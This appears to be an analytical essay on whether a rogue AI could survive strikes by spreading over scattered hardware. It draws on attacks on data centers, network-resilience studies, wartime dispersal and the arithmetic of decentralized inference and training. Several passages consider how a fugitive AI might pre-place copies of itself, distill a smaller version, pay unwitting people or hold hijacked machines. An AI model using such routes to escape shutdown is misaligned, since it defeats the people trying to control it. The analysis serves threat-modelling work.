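According to the Justice Department, Pendley hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers, and he wanted to bring down what he called the oligarchy in power. His 70 percent figure resembles the baseless claim about Northern Virginia's share of internet traffic. Even by his own estimate, recorded in the criminal complaint, that 70 percent was spread across 24 buildings and only three of them stood next to each other, so destroying those three would have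 removed about 9 percent.

Destroying one building would have achieved even less. Amazon's region there has six availability zones, each with at least one data center, and Amazon builds its services to withstand the loss of any one zone. An explosion could have killed staff and destroyed the data of customers without backups, but most of the internet would have kept working.

### Repeated strikes in Ukraine and Russia

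States have since attacked many more buildings than Pendley could have. Ukraine's prime minister said that Russian strikes damaged around ten data centers in Kyiv in September 2026 (UNN, *Around ten data centers were damaged in Kyiv in September*, 2026). One attack cut off the internet for about 100,000 households in and around the city. Another destroyed a data center that housed equipment belonging to the hosting company MiroHost.

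The effect on services depended largely on what backup the owners had elsewhere. The telecom company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Cosmonova's data center had to shut down the next day, and several television channels went off the air. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* that knocking out the whole country's internet would be extremely difficult. But duplicate equipment is expensive, and many providers don't have enough of it.

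Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's leading internet and AI company. Drones hit its data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir on October 8, 9 and 11. After the first attack, Yandex said its core consumer services were unaffected and advised cloud customers to use other zones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026). After the third, it called the remaining setup unstable and told customers to use any other recovery plans they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). As in the Emirates, the company could absorb the first loss far more easily than the later ones.

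Yandex took until the end of October to restore its key services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» раскрыл, сколько клиентских данных потеряно из-за атак на дата-центры* (2026). By November 10 it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest was permanently lost, but customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* reports that the company now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its cloud over more locations.

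These strikes also came closer than any others to an attack on AI training. Yandex had two of its three AI supercomputers at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a report by the Russian outlet T-Invariant that all three may have been disabled. Yandex later said that none was damaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. Yandex has an obvious reason to play down its losses, but T-Invariant seems to have based its report largely on the machines' locations. Even if none was damaged, Yandex had to take them out of service to move them, so the attacks still interrupted their work.

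The three machines were tiny by the standards of an American AI campus. Their peak ratings in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) add up to about 70 petaflops of computing speed. An H100 reaches about 0.067 petaflops at the high numerical precision used in supercomputer rankings, so together the machines equaled roughly 1,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has well over a thousand times that computing power.

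Nobody has yet attacked a large AI campus. Russia carried out a sustained campaign of strikes on internet and hosting companies in Kyiv, and Iran hit general cloud data centers. A single strike might disable only a small part of a large campus, or the resulting fire and loss of power might close all of it for months. Its owner would also have to replace hundreds of thousands of scarce chips if they were destroyed.

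None of these operators was an AI trying to stay running. Amazon's customers had contracts, money and Amazon's help in moving, which a rogue AI might lack once people knew about it. But many of those customers moved only after the first strikes, and some never moved, whereas an AI that expected an attack could have placed copies of itself elsewhere beforehand.

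## Does spreading out protect a system under attack?

An AI that puts copies of itself in many places before an attack will probably survive, but it may keep very little of its computing capacity. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system runs on n sites of equal size, and an attack destroys each site with probability q, whatever happens to the others. The attack destroys all of them with probability q^n, so the chance that at least one survives is

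1 − q^n.

The share of capacity that survives, on average, is

1 − q.

Adding sites raises the chance that something survives but leaves the average surviving capacity unchanged. If each site has a 99 percent chance of being lost, the results are:

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one survives | Average surviving capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1% |
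| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

If each site has a 1 percent chance of surviving, an owner with 500 sites will almost certainly keep at least one, but only five on average. Putting all the capacity in a single site preserves the same share on average, because there is a 1 percent chance of keeping everything. An owner with 500 sites has almost no chance of keeping even a tenth of the capacity. Dispersal therefore suits a system that can restart from one copy, but it could harm a system that is useless without a large part of its capacity.

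The calculation assumes that q, the chance that any given site is destroyed, stays the same however many sites there are. In practice, dispersal often lowers q. An attacker with ten missiles that never miss can destroy every site if there are five, but only 2 percent of them if there are 500. Small sites may also be harder to find. Dispersal therefore also protects capacity as long as the attacker is short of weapons or information.

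### When sites fail together

The formula for survival also assumes that the sites fail independently. Suppose instead that the 500 sites rely on five control systems, 100 sites on each, and that an attacker can disable each control system with probability 0.99. All the sites on one control system then fail or survive together. The chance that any survive is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent, which is no better than with five sites.

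Even an unlikely failure shared by all sites limits how much spreading out can help. If a flaw in their common software has a 5 percent chance of disabling every site at once, the system's chance of survival can't exceed 95 percent, no matter how many sites it has.

In *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), Paul Baran, a RAND engineer who studied how communications could survive a nuclear war, advised planners to add spare parts whose failures would have largely unrelated causes. If the causes are fully unrelated, the chance of total failure falls exponentially as parts are added, because each new part multiplies it by that part's own chance of failing. Distance alone doesn't guarantee this independence. In 2024, for example, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time.

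### Baran's distributed network

Sites that survive may still be useless if they can't reach each other. The US Air Force wanted several hundred communication stations to stay in contact after an enemy attack, and Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compares ways of connecting them. In a centralized network, every station links to one central station, so destroying the center cuts off all the others from each other. A decentralized network joins several of these centralized networks, so it doesn't rely entirely on one point, but an attacker can still break it up by destroying a few points. In a distributed network, the stations form a mesh with many possible routes between any two of them.

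Baran simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations, arranged in 18 rows of 18. He counted a station as a survivor only if it was intact and still connected to the largest group of intact stations. This was a strict test, since smaller groups counted as lost even if their stations could still communicate with each other.

He varied both the strength of the attack and the number of links. A network with a redundancy level of one has the fewest links that can connect every station, and a level of three means three times as many. A level of about three was enough to withstand very heavy attacks with almost no losses beyond the stations the attack destroyed directly. Adding more links helped little. However, each network held together only up to a certain strength of attack, and beyond that point it fell apart quickly.

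If an attack destroys each station with a probability of 50 percent, about half are lost, however well the network connects the rest. The best result in Baran's simulations was therefore 1 − q, the same as in the formula for surviving capacity. The mesh prevented the additional loss of intact stations that nobody could reach.

The links could be cheap and unreliable. When all the stations were working, links that were out of order half the time barely affected the network. The network's resilience depended on the stations' ability to find new routes after the damage. Baran also tested a system that assigned each pair of stations three separate routes in advance, and it lost far more of its connections.

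An attacker might have to cut 32 links to split such a network in two. Baran calculated that if each weapon had a 50 percent chance of destroying a link, the attacker would need 288 weapons for a success rate above 90 percent. The largest remaining group would still contain almost half of the original stations and could keep operating if it had its own alternative command.

### Networks with hubs

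No station in Baran's mesh mattered much more than the others. Many real networks seem to have a few hubs with an enormous number of links, while most nodes have only one or two. In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two kinds in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, using computer models with 10,000 nodes each. They removed nodes either at random or in order, starting with the best connected.

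In a network with hubs, removing a random 5 percent of the nodes did not change the average number of steps between those that remained. Random removal mostly hits minor nodes because most nodes are minor. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled the average distance, and removing about 18 percent in this way broke the network into many isolated pieces. A network without hubs lasted until about 28 percent of its nodes were gone, and it made little difference which ones were removed.

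Albert and colleagues then ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5 percent of the nodes did not change the distances between the rest, but removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled them. Removing about 3 percent this way, fewer than 200 nodes, broke the map into disconnected pieces. The researchers concluded that the internet withstands accidents well but is extremely vulnerable to an attacker who picks the right targets.

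Internet engineers disputed this. *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) used small models to show that a network can have highly connected nodes without depending on them. The models had the same numbers of links per node, arranged differently. One had its hubs in the center. Another imitated Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, with fast, sparsely linked routers in the middle and highly connected ones at the edge. A router can handle only so much data, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. The network modeled on Abilene could carry over a hundred times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, which became jammed. Even after substantial damage, it outperformed the intact network with central hubs. Losing its most connected routers did little harm to anyone but the local users they served.

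The evidence for hubs was also weak. Much of it came from traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses data passes through on the way to a destination. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle explain in *Mathematics and the Internet* that traceroute can count one router several times under different addresses, and can make a provider's entire internal network look like a single machine with a huge number of connections.

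Most of this criticism concerns physical routers, whereas the nodes on Albert and colleagues' map were whole networks, each controlled by one organization. The links included business relationships as well as cables. Willinger and colleagues think the data for that kind of map are also inadequate. A bomb can't remove one of these nodes anyway, because one company's network may have equipment in hundreds of cities. The hub result is mathematically sound and applies to any system that routes everything through a few central points, but it describes the physical internet poorly.

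Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet's real weakness lies in the rules that all its parts follow. The network handles a component that stops much better than one that keeps running and misbehaves. Worms and viruses exploit the same mechanisms that keep data moving after damage. A dispersed AI whose copies trust each other's messages might have this weakness too, and an attacker could do more damage by taking over one copy than by destroying it.

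### Germany's scattered aircraft factories

The stations in these models all do the same job, whereas factories depend on one another's products, which makes dispersing them more expensive. In 1943 and 1944, American and British bombers attacked the German aircraft industry, and Germany moved much of its production out of large plants into a wide network of small, concealed plants. US government investigators later examined the factories and records and questioned German officials, and their findings are in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947).

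German aircraft output at first kept rising. Germany delivered 39,807 aircraft to its air force in 1944, although the Allies had officially predicted only 22,440. Dispersal partly explains the Allies' error, since they no longer knew where many important factories were, but it doesn't explain the increase in output. Before the main bombing campaign, the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it was using, and most factories worked a single shift. Managers had also prepared the expansion of early 1944 six to nine months in advance.

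The investigators estimated that the attacks reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. They attributed about half of the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and the other half to dispersal and the inefficiency of working in scattered plants. By this estimate, spreading out reduced production by around 9,000 aircraft, or an eighth of the 71,000 that Germany could have built without the attacks.

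Dispersing Germany's aircraft factories interrupted production, divided managers' attention among more sites, and meant that parts had to travel farther. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as much aircraft production if it had left the factories where they were. The loss estimates all rest on a guess about what an undisturbed industry would have produced, and the investigators admitted that they couldn't separate the effects of the different kinds of attack.

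A scattered industry needs a lot of transport. Germany's aircraft assembly plants had become hard to damage from the air, but they still needed engines, fuselages and instruments from elsewhere. In the fall of 1944, bombers were no longer concentrating on aircraft factories, but attacks on railways and fuel reduced production anyway, and intact plants were left waiting for parts that the railways couldn't deliver. The investigators wrote that "dispersal defeated itself." Germany then began to bring factories back together underground, at enormous expense and too late to affect the war.

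The investigators also thought that the Allies should have attacked earlier stages of manufacture, such as engine plants and the forges that made crankshafts. Jet fighter production relied on a few foundries for some specialized castings. Scattering the final stage of production does little to protect it if it still depends on a handful of suppliers.

Destroying a concentrated supplier doesn't always stop the production that depends on it. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from around the town of Schweinfurt, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). An American raid in August 1943 cut the town's output to 35 percent of its previous level the following month, and the attackers lost 62 of their 228 bombers in a second raid in October. Aircraft production hardly suffered, because manufacturers had large stocks of bearings, engineers redesigned equipment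 to use fewer of them, and other plants increased their output. Losing a supplier stops production only if the stocks run out before the supply returns and nobody finds a substitute.

### Ukraine's power plants and substations

Electricity is much harder to stockpile than ball bearings, because the grid has to supply it almost exactly as people use it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had about 38 GW of capacity that operators could turn on when needed. UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare*, using figures from the International Energy Agency, reports that Ukraine lost 19 GW in the first year through occupation, damage and destruction. After further attacks in spring 2024, it had about 12 GW left.

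Russia could knock out a lot of Ukraine's generating capacity by hitting a few large power plants. In 2024 it knocked out 9 GW by hitting eight thermal and five hydroelectric plants, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine braces for renewed blackouts amid new wave of Russian attacks*. That averages nearly 700 MW per plant. In Ukrinform's *Decentralisation of the Energy System Is a Recipe for Salvation in Wartime*, the head of the grid operator Ukrenergo says that the grid had over a hundred main substations and almost 30,000 local ones before the war. Engineers could often restore supply by sending electricity around the damage, much as Baran's stations found new routes. The Ukrenergo head thought this was why Russia was concentrating on power plants.

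Enough strikes can still wear down a grid. In the fall of 2025, Russia damaged 8 GW of generating capacity, and Ukraine had restored about half of it by December. By the end of that year, officials had counted over 2,000 strikes on grids, compared with about 440 on other energy facilities, and Russia was disabling an average of 60 transformers a month, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *As of Dec, energy companies restore half of 8 GW of generation*. These counts suggest that a system with thousands of parts takes much more effort to attack, though they don't measure how much each strike destroyed.

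Available conventional capacity fell as low as 10.5 GW that winter, while peak demand was about 18 GW, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. A year later, on November 7, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed, but that damage to substations and power lines was causing serious shortages in Kyiv and several regions. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reports that spare power in western Ukraine and imports from Europe can't make up for shortages in the east, because the lines linking west and east can't carry enough.

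Small generators near their users depend less on long power lines. The head of Ukrenergo argued that destroying hundreds or thousands of small plants would take tens of thousands of missiles. Ukraine's small plants produce up to 20 MW each, according to Telegraf's *Мини-ТЭЦ не перекроют потери?* (2026). Russia would therefore have to destroy at least 35 of them to remove as much capacity as it did with an average large plant in 2024.

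Ukraine has built too few small power plants to fully test whether spreading out generation protects a grid. It brought 225 MW of small-scale generation into service in 2024 and 762 MW in 2025, according to Halyna Roiuk's *Майже 3 ГВт потребує Україна у 2026 році*. The government planned another 1.5 GW of small gas plants for 2026 but was behind schedule by April, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia’s energy campaign failed to break Ukraine* (2026). In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s distributed generation program has failed*, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, says that Ukraine has built only about 700 MW of small gas generation to cover a shortage of 7,000 MW. That is about the capacity of one of the large plants it lost in 2024. Kudrytskyi now runs a company that develops decentralized energy, so he has a commercial interest in expanding it, but Ukrenergo also says that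 small plants can't yet replace the large ones.

Funding and installation have been bigger obstacles than Russian missiles. According to Telegraf, about 250 small plants that produce both heat and electricity were running at the start of 2026, while some 200 more stood unused because nobody had paid to connect them.

The small units have been more useful for keeping essential services going. EUIdeas' *Surviving the winter* describes how they help communities do this during outages. A hospital or pumping station needs only a tiny part of the country's electricity, so a local generator can help it greatly while barely reducing the national shortage. But according to a Foreign Policy article summarized by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, none of Ukraine's medical facilities is fully independent of the grid for even a few hours.

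Small generators also need fuel. The Baker Institute (2024), a research center at Rice University, recommended gas and diesel units partly because Ukraine could supply them through its existing pipelines and a diesel network that had held up well during the war. But Russia has since attacked gas production as well. Ten gas generators in ten towns are hard to hit one by one, but they could all stop if they share a pipeline and it runs out of gas. Solar panels don't need fuel, but they produce nothing at night and little on a dark November day.

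Green Deal Ukraina, a Ukrainian energy research project, recommends keeping large power plants and adding small generators for the most important users.

### Parts that can work alone

In Germany and Ukraine, dispersal did more to help the system survive than to maintain its output. It also moved the weak point to whatever connected or supplied the parts, which was the railways in Germany and may be the gas network in Ukraine. How much a dispersed system can still do after an attack depends largely on whether each part is useful by itself. A generator with a full fuel tank can light a hospital when the national grid is down, but a factory that makes only wings depends on other factories to produce an aircraft.

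If an AI ran a complete copy on every host, each copy could keep running without the others, though it would still need a network connection to act on the outside world. If the surviving copies could also find new hosts, their numbers might recover even after a severe attack that left only 1 percent of them.

An AI too large for any one of its hosts would be more like the aircraft industry, because it would have to divide the model among several machines. A lost machine or a slow connection could then stop the whole group. Scattering a training run would create even heavier traffic between machines.

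## Can a frontier model run and be trained on scattered hardware?

The minimum hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to read a large part of the weights for each piece of output. A model too big for the chips' fast memory needs more chips or runs much more slowly.

### The smallest host for a trillion-parameter model

The individual numbers in a model's weights are called parameters. The memory a running model needs is

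parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each conversation.

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file to a half or a quarter of its original size but loses some accuracy.

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, makes a good example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte each, they take up 525 GB. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, 1,128 GB in all, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 GB. The weights alone would need:

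| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight-chip servers | 24 GB gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 2 | 88 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 1 | 44 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 1 | 22 |

At 4 bits per weight, one server holds the whole model with more than half its memory free. Twenty-two gaming cards could also hold it, but they would have only 3 GB free in total, so in practice it would probably take closer to 30 cards.

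A model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written. Without these results, it would have to reprocess the whole conversation before each new token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model, needs about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 50 GB, more than two gaming cards can hold. Agents easily reach that length because they read files and web pages as they work. Many newer models store these results more compactly, but each additional conversation still needs its own memory.

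Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each token, because it selects a few of its many groups of weights, known as experts. This makes it faster, since the chips read about 26 GB per token instead of 525 GB. Even the smallest host must still hold all 525 GB, because the next token may need different experts.

It does make it more practical to run the model from ordinary computer memory, which is slower and cheaper than the memory on AI chips. A machine with 600 GB of ordinary memory that can read 400 GB a second could produce at most about 15 tokens a second (400 ÷ 26). The smallest host for a model of this kind may therefore be a large workstation with no AI chips, if its user can accept that speed.

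The largest open-weight models are getting bigger. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, had 675 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025). At 4 bits, its weights would have fitted on 15 gaming cards, and those of its successor eleven months later on 22, though either model fits on one server.

Developers of closed frontier models do not publish the models' sizes. A table by Epoch AI lists the 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and has no figure for any later closed model. If a closed model had five times as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, its weights at 4 bits would take up about 2,600 GB, which would require three eight-chip servers or 110 gaming cards. Three servers fit in a corner of a company's server room, so even a model of that size would not need a campus to run.

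### One token every second and a half

A group of machines can share a model that is too large for any one machine. Usually, each machine holds a consecutive run of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The first machine runs a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last machine produces the next token and sends it back to the first. The model needs each token to compute the next, so one pass through all the machines must finish before another can begin.

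If 30 home computers share the model and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next, each token takes

30 × 0.05 s = 1.5 s,

even if the chips calculate instantly. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, would take 25 minutes. Models that reason at length before they answer would suffer more. A chain of reasoning 20,000 tokens long would take over eight hours.

Data centers are far faster. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that predicts 56 tokens a second for a 405-billion-parameter model and 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model, similar to the speeds of commercial services in 2024. At 56 tokens a second, the same 20,000 tokens would take six minutes.

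Better chips would hardly speed up the 30 home computers, because almost all of the delay is in the network. Using fewer machines or placing them closer together would reduce that delay. Five machines with six gaming cards each could produce a token every quarter of a second. Thirty machines in one city could be at least as fast if a message between them took only 5 milliseconds. In a single building, the network delay would nearly disappear.

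*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that applies this to graphics cards lent by volunteers. The software keeps each chain within one region and uses as few machines as possible, because each extra machine adds more delay than it saves in calculation. This exposes the whole chain to the same regional power cut, so an AI trying to survive an attack would have a reason to spread each chain over a wide area. It could also keep the faster arrangement and run separate chains in different regions.

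### Many slow conversations

A chain handling one conversation leaves 29 of its 30 machines idle at any moment, but those machines can work on other conversations in the meantime. If the chain handled 300 conversations and each advanced by one token every 1.5 seconds, it would produce 200 tokens a second in total. Each conversation would still be slow, and the machines would need working memory for all 300.

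Data centers also handle many requests together to increase their output. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects benchmark results for servers with eight H100 chips. One server running Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits produced up to 4,572 tokens a second across all its requests when the inputs were short. With inputs of 20,000 tokens, the total fell to 370 tokens a second.

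A rogue AI on scattered machines could therefore still do a lot of work that splits into independent tasks, such as reading thousands of documents or writing to thousands of people, but it would do badly at work where each step depends on the last. If defenders changed their tactics every hour and the AI needed eight hours to produce a response, its responses would always be out of date.

### Home connections and missing machines

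In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) divided a 30-billion-parameter model among three RTX 5090 gaming cards, one each in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and ran 32 requests at once. Communication took up 57 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the same software ran in a data center.

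At each step, a machine passed on 416 kilobytes for the 32 requests, or 13 kilobytes per token. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits a second, fast enough to send 13 kilobytes in under 2 milliseconds. So while the model is writing a single answer, the connection's delay matters much more than its capacity.

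When the model reads, the machines have to pass on results for every token of the input. For a 10,000-token document, each machine has to send 130 MB, which takes about 17 seconds to upload. If each of 30 machines waited for all the results from the one before it, the model would need almost nine minutes to read the document. Working on several portions of the document at once can cut this time considerably, but a larger model also sends more data per token. An agent that reads much more than it writes could spend most of its time waiting for uploads.

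Home computers also get switched off, and a chain with a missing machine can't produce anything. If each of the 30 machines is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 30 are available together only 21 percent of the time (0.95^30). At 99 percent each, they are all available 74 percent of the time. Keeping two machines for every part of the model raises the figure in the 95 percent case from 21 to 93 percent, but takes twice the hardware.

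A machine that drops out also loses the working memory for its part of each conversation, and its replacement has to recalculate it. If the replacement doesn't already have the right part of the weights, it has to download about 17.5 GB, a thirtieth of the 525 GB. Downloading it from one home computer would take about 40 minutes.

Tong and colleagues deal with changing conditions by having every machine report its speed and connection delays to a shared directory every second or two. For each request, the software picks the fastest set of machines that covers all the layers in order. It can combine parts of several copies of the model to route a request around a slow or missing machine, much as Baran's mesh rerouted messages.

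This flexibility would matter in an attack. If 3,000 machines were arranged in 100 chains of 30 and an attack destroyed half the machines at random, any particular chain would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping intact. The 1,500 surviving machines could still form up to 50 new chains if they could find each other and together held every part of the weights. With all 50 chains running, the AI would have lost half its capacity, the same as if each machine had worked alone, plus any loss from reorganizing.

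### Speeds from Petals to BlockTrain

Petals, released in 2022, first showed that volunteers could run a large model this way. It split BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, among participants' graphics cards, and its developers reported generating about one token a second on consumer hardware. Tong and colleagues say that the slowest participants often slowed the whole system down because it had no overall plan for assigning layers to machines.

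Later systems have improved on this, mostly through better planning. Parallax, running models of up to tens of billions of parameters on real volunteer machines, processed requests 1.58 times as fast on average as earlier decentralized systems, and up to 3.6 times as fast. Chen and colleagues achieved up to 1.76 times the throughput of Petals and another earlier system, and cut average delays by up to 43 percent. They designed their software for jobs that can wait, such as processing a large set of documents overnight. Both groups measured their gains against other scattered systems, so the results do not show that home computers are catching up with data centers.

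One of Chen and colleagues' techniques reduces the delay per token by having a small model on the user's machine predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions in one trip through the chain. If it accepts four tokens per trip, the 30-machine chain produces about 2.7 tokens a second instead of 0.67. But the predictions add to the traffic, and over slow connections they can add more time than they save. Chen and colleagues trained a filter to discard unpromising predictions before the machines send them.

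*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) measured 2.80 to 2.86 tokens a second for the ordinary one-token-per-trip method, over a chain of only three stages spanning three regions. BlockTrain's own design generates an entire sequence in a single trip, so it incurs the network delay once per answer. If models built this way proved as capable as ordinary ones, they would avoid much of the slowdown from scattering a model. The test models had random weights, so the experiment measured their speed but not whether they could write sensible text.

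These experiments support speeds of a few tokens a second for smaller models on a few well-connected machines. None comes close to running a trillion-parameter model on 30 machines in 30 homes, and the arithmetic suggests that a bigger model spread over more places would be slower.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

An AI could avoid the network delay by using a smaller model that fits on a single gaming card. At 4 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and can read it at about 1,800 GB a second. This allows up to about 110 tokens a second, well over a hundred times the speed of the 30-machine chain.

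Models that can run on a single consumer graphics card are less capable than the frontier models of their time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models for a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, for example, scored 74 percent in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent the previous December, and GPT-5 reached 85 percent in August.

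Epoch warns that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. A test of science questions also doesn't measure whether a model can work through a long task, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. A fugitive AI would need to do all three.

The data behind this estimate end in August 2025, so it is unclear whether the gap for gaming cards has narrowed since. When open-weight models of all sizes are included, the gap has not narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Small models also become more capable every year,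 so even with a constant lag of 12 months, a gaming card could run a model comparable to today's frontier a year from now.

A large model can also help train a small one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the output of its much larger R1 model. That version scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's table, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's own version at that size. A rogue AI might use this method to make a smaller version of itself for weaker machines. It would need to do so while it still had the hardware for training, and the smaller version might not share all its abilities or aims.

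### Why training needs so much more traffic

During inference, machines in a chain exchange a few kilobytes per token, but during training they have to synchronize an update to every weight in the model.

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give each machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each machine calculates how every weight should change to improve the model's results on that machine's data. These proposed changes are called gradients, and there is one for each weight. The machines average their gradients, apply the same update, and move on to the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a data center may repeat these steps several times a second.

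Home internet connections are far too slow to train a frontier model by exchanging full gradients at every update. Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, its gradients come to about 2.7 TB, which every machine would have to exchange at each update. At 60 megabits a second, one update would take about 8 days, and the training run's roughly 235,000 updates would take some 5,000 years.

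*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that training requires far more communication than inference. Its calculation leaves out training methods designed for scattered machines, which reduce the difference considerably.

The best known of these methods is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The machines then combine the total change each has made and start the next round from the same weights. According to Epoch, the machines could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of 500.

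Machines can also send less data at each exchange. They can round each change to 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. To spend less time waiting, they can exchange one part of the model while they continue to train the others.

If these methods worked equally well for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a 500-fold reduction would cut the 5,000 years to 10, and sending 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. That is no longer absurdly long, but each machine would still need enough memory to train a complete copy of the model, far more than any ordinary home computer has. DiLoCo is therefore better suited to small data centers than to gaming computers.

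Model quality also falls as the number of machines grows. In experiments that Epoch cites, going from one machine to eight reduced quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. If this pattern continued to 10,000 machines, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralized training, divides a model among machines so that none has to hold all of it. Its method compresses the results that pass between layers by up to 100 times. The machines spend a larger share of their time computing as the model grows, because doubling the width of its layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation. Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers' computers.

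### The largest runs over the internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was among the largest models trained from scratch over the internet by the end of 2025. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The machines alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging their updates for 7 minutes, so they spent over four fifths of the time training.

Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of AI capabilities, roughly level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model trained with about the same amount of compute. Scattering the run therefore seems to have lowered the model's quality very little. INTELLECT-1 was weak because it was trained with little compute. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in September 2026, scores 166 on the same index.

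The other large runs that Epoch counted were Pluralis' 8-billion-parameter model and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research. The largest of the three used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model on the largest active network that Epoch could find, which trained at about one three-hundredth the speed of a frontier data center. At that speed, the network would have needed about twenty years to match Grok 4's training compute.

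Epoch found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch considers it unlikely that internet training networks will reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, connected enough home computers to carry out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train the original GPT-4. The world's Bitcoin mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a frontier training run. From these two cases, Epoch estimates that internet training networks could still grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

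Volunteers and Bitcoin miners chose to take part, so both cases make the task look easier than it would be for a rogue AI. It would have to keep control of a huge number of machines for months while their owners and the authorities tried to take them back. It might be able to pay people who didn't know what they were training, but it would then depend on having money and keeping the secret.

A rogue AI could improve the model it already has instead of training a successor from scratch. It could do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training software strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computation is inference, because the model has to generate all the attempts. The machines that generate them can use weights that are a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for every update.

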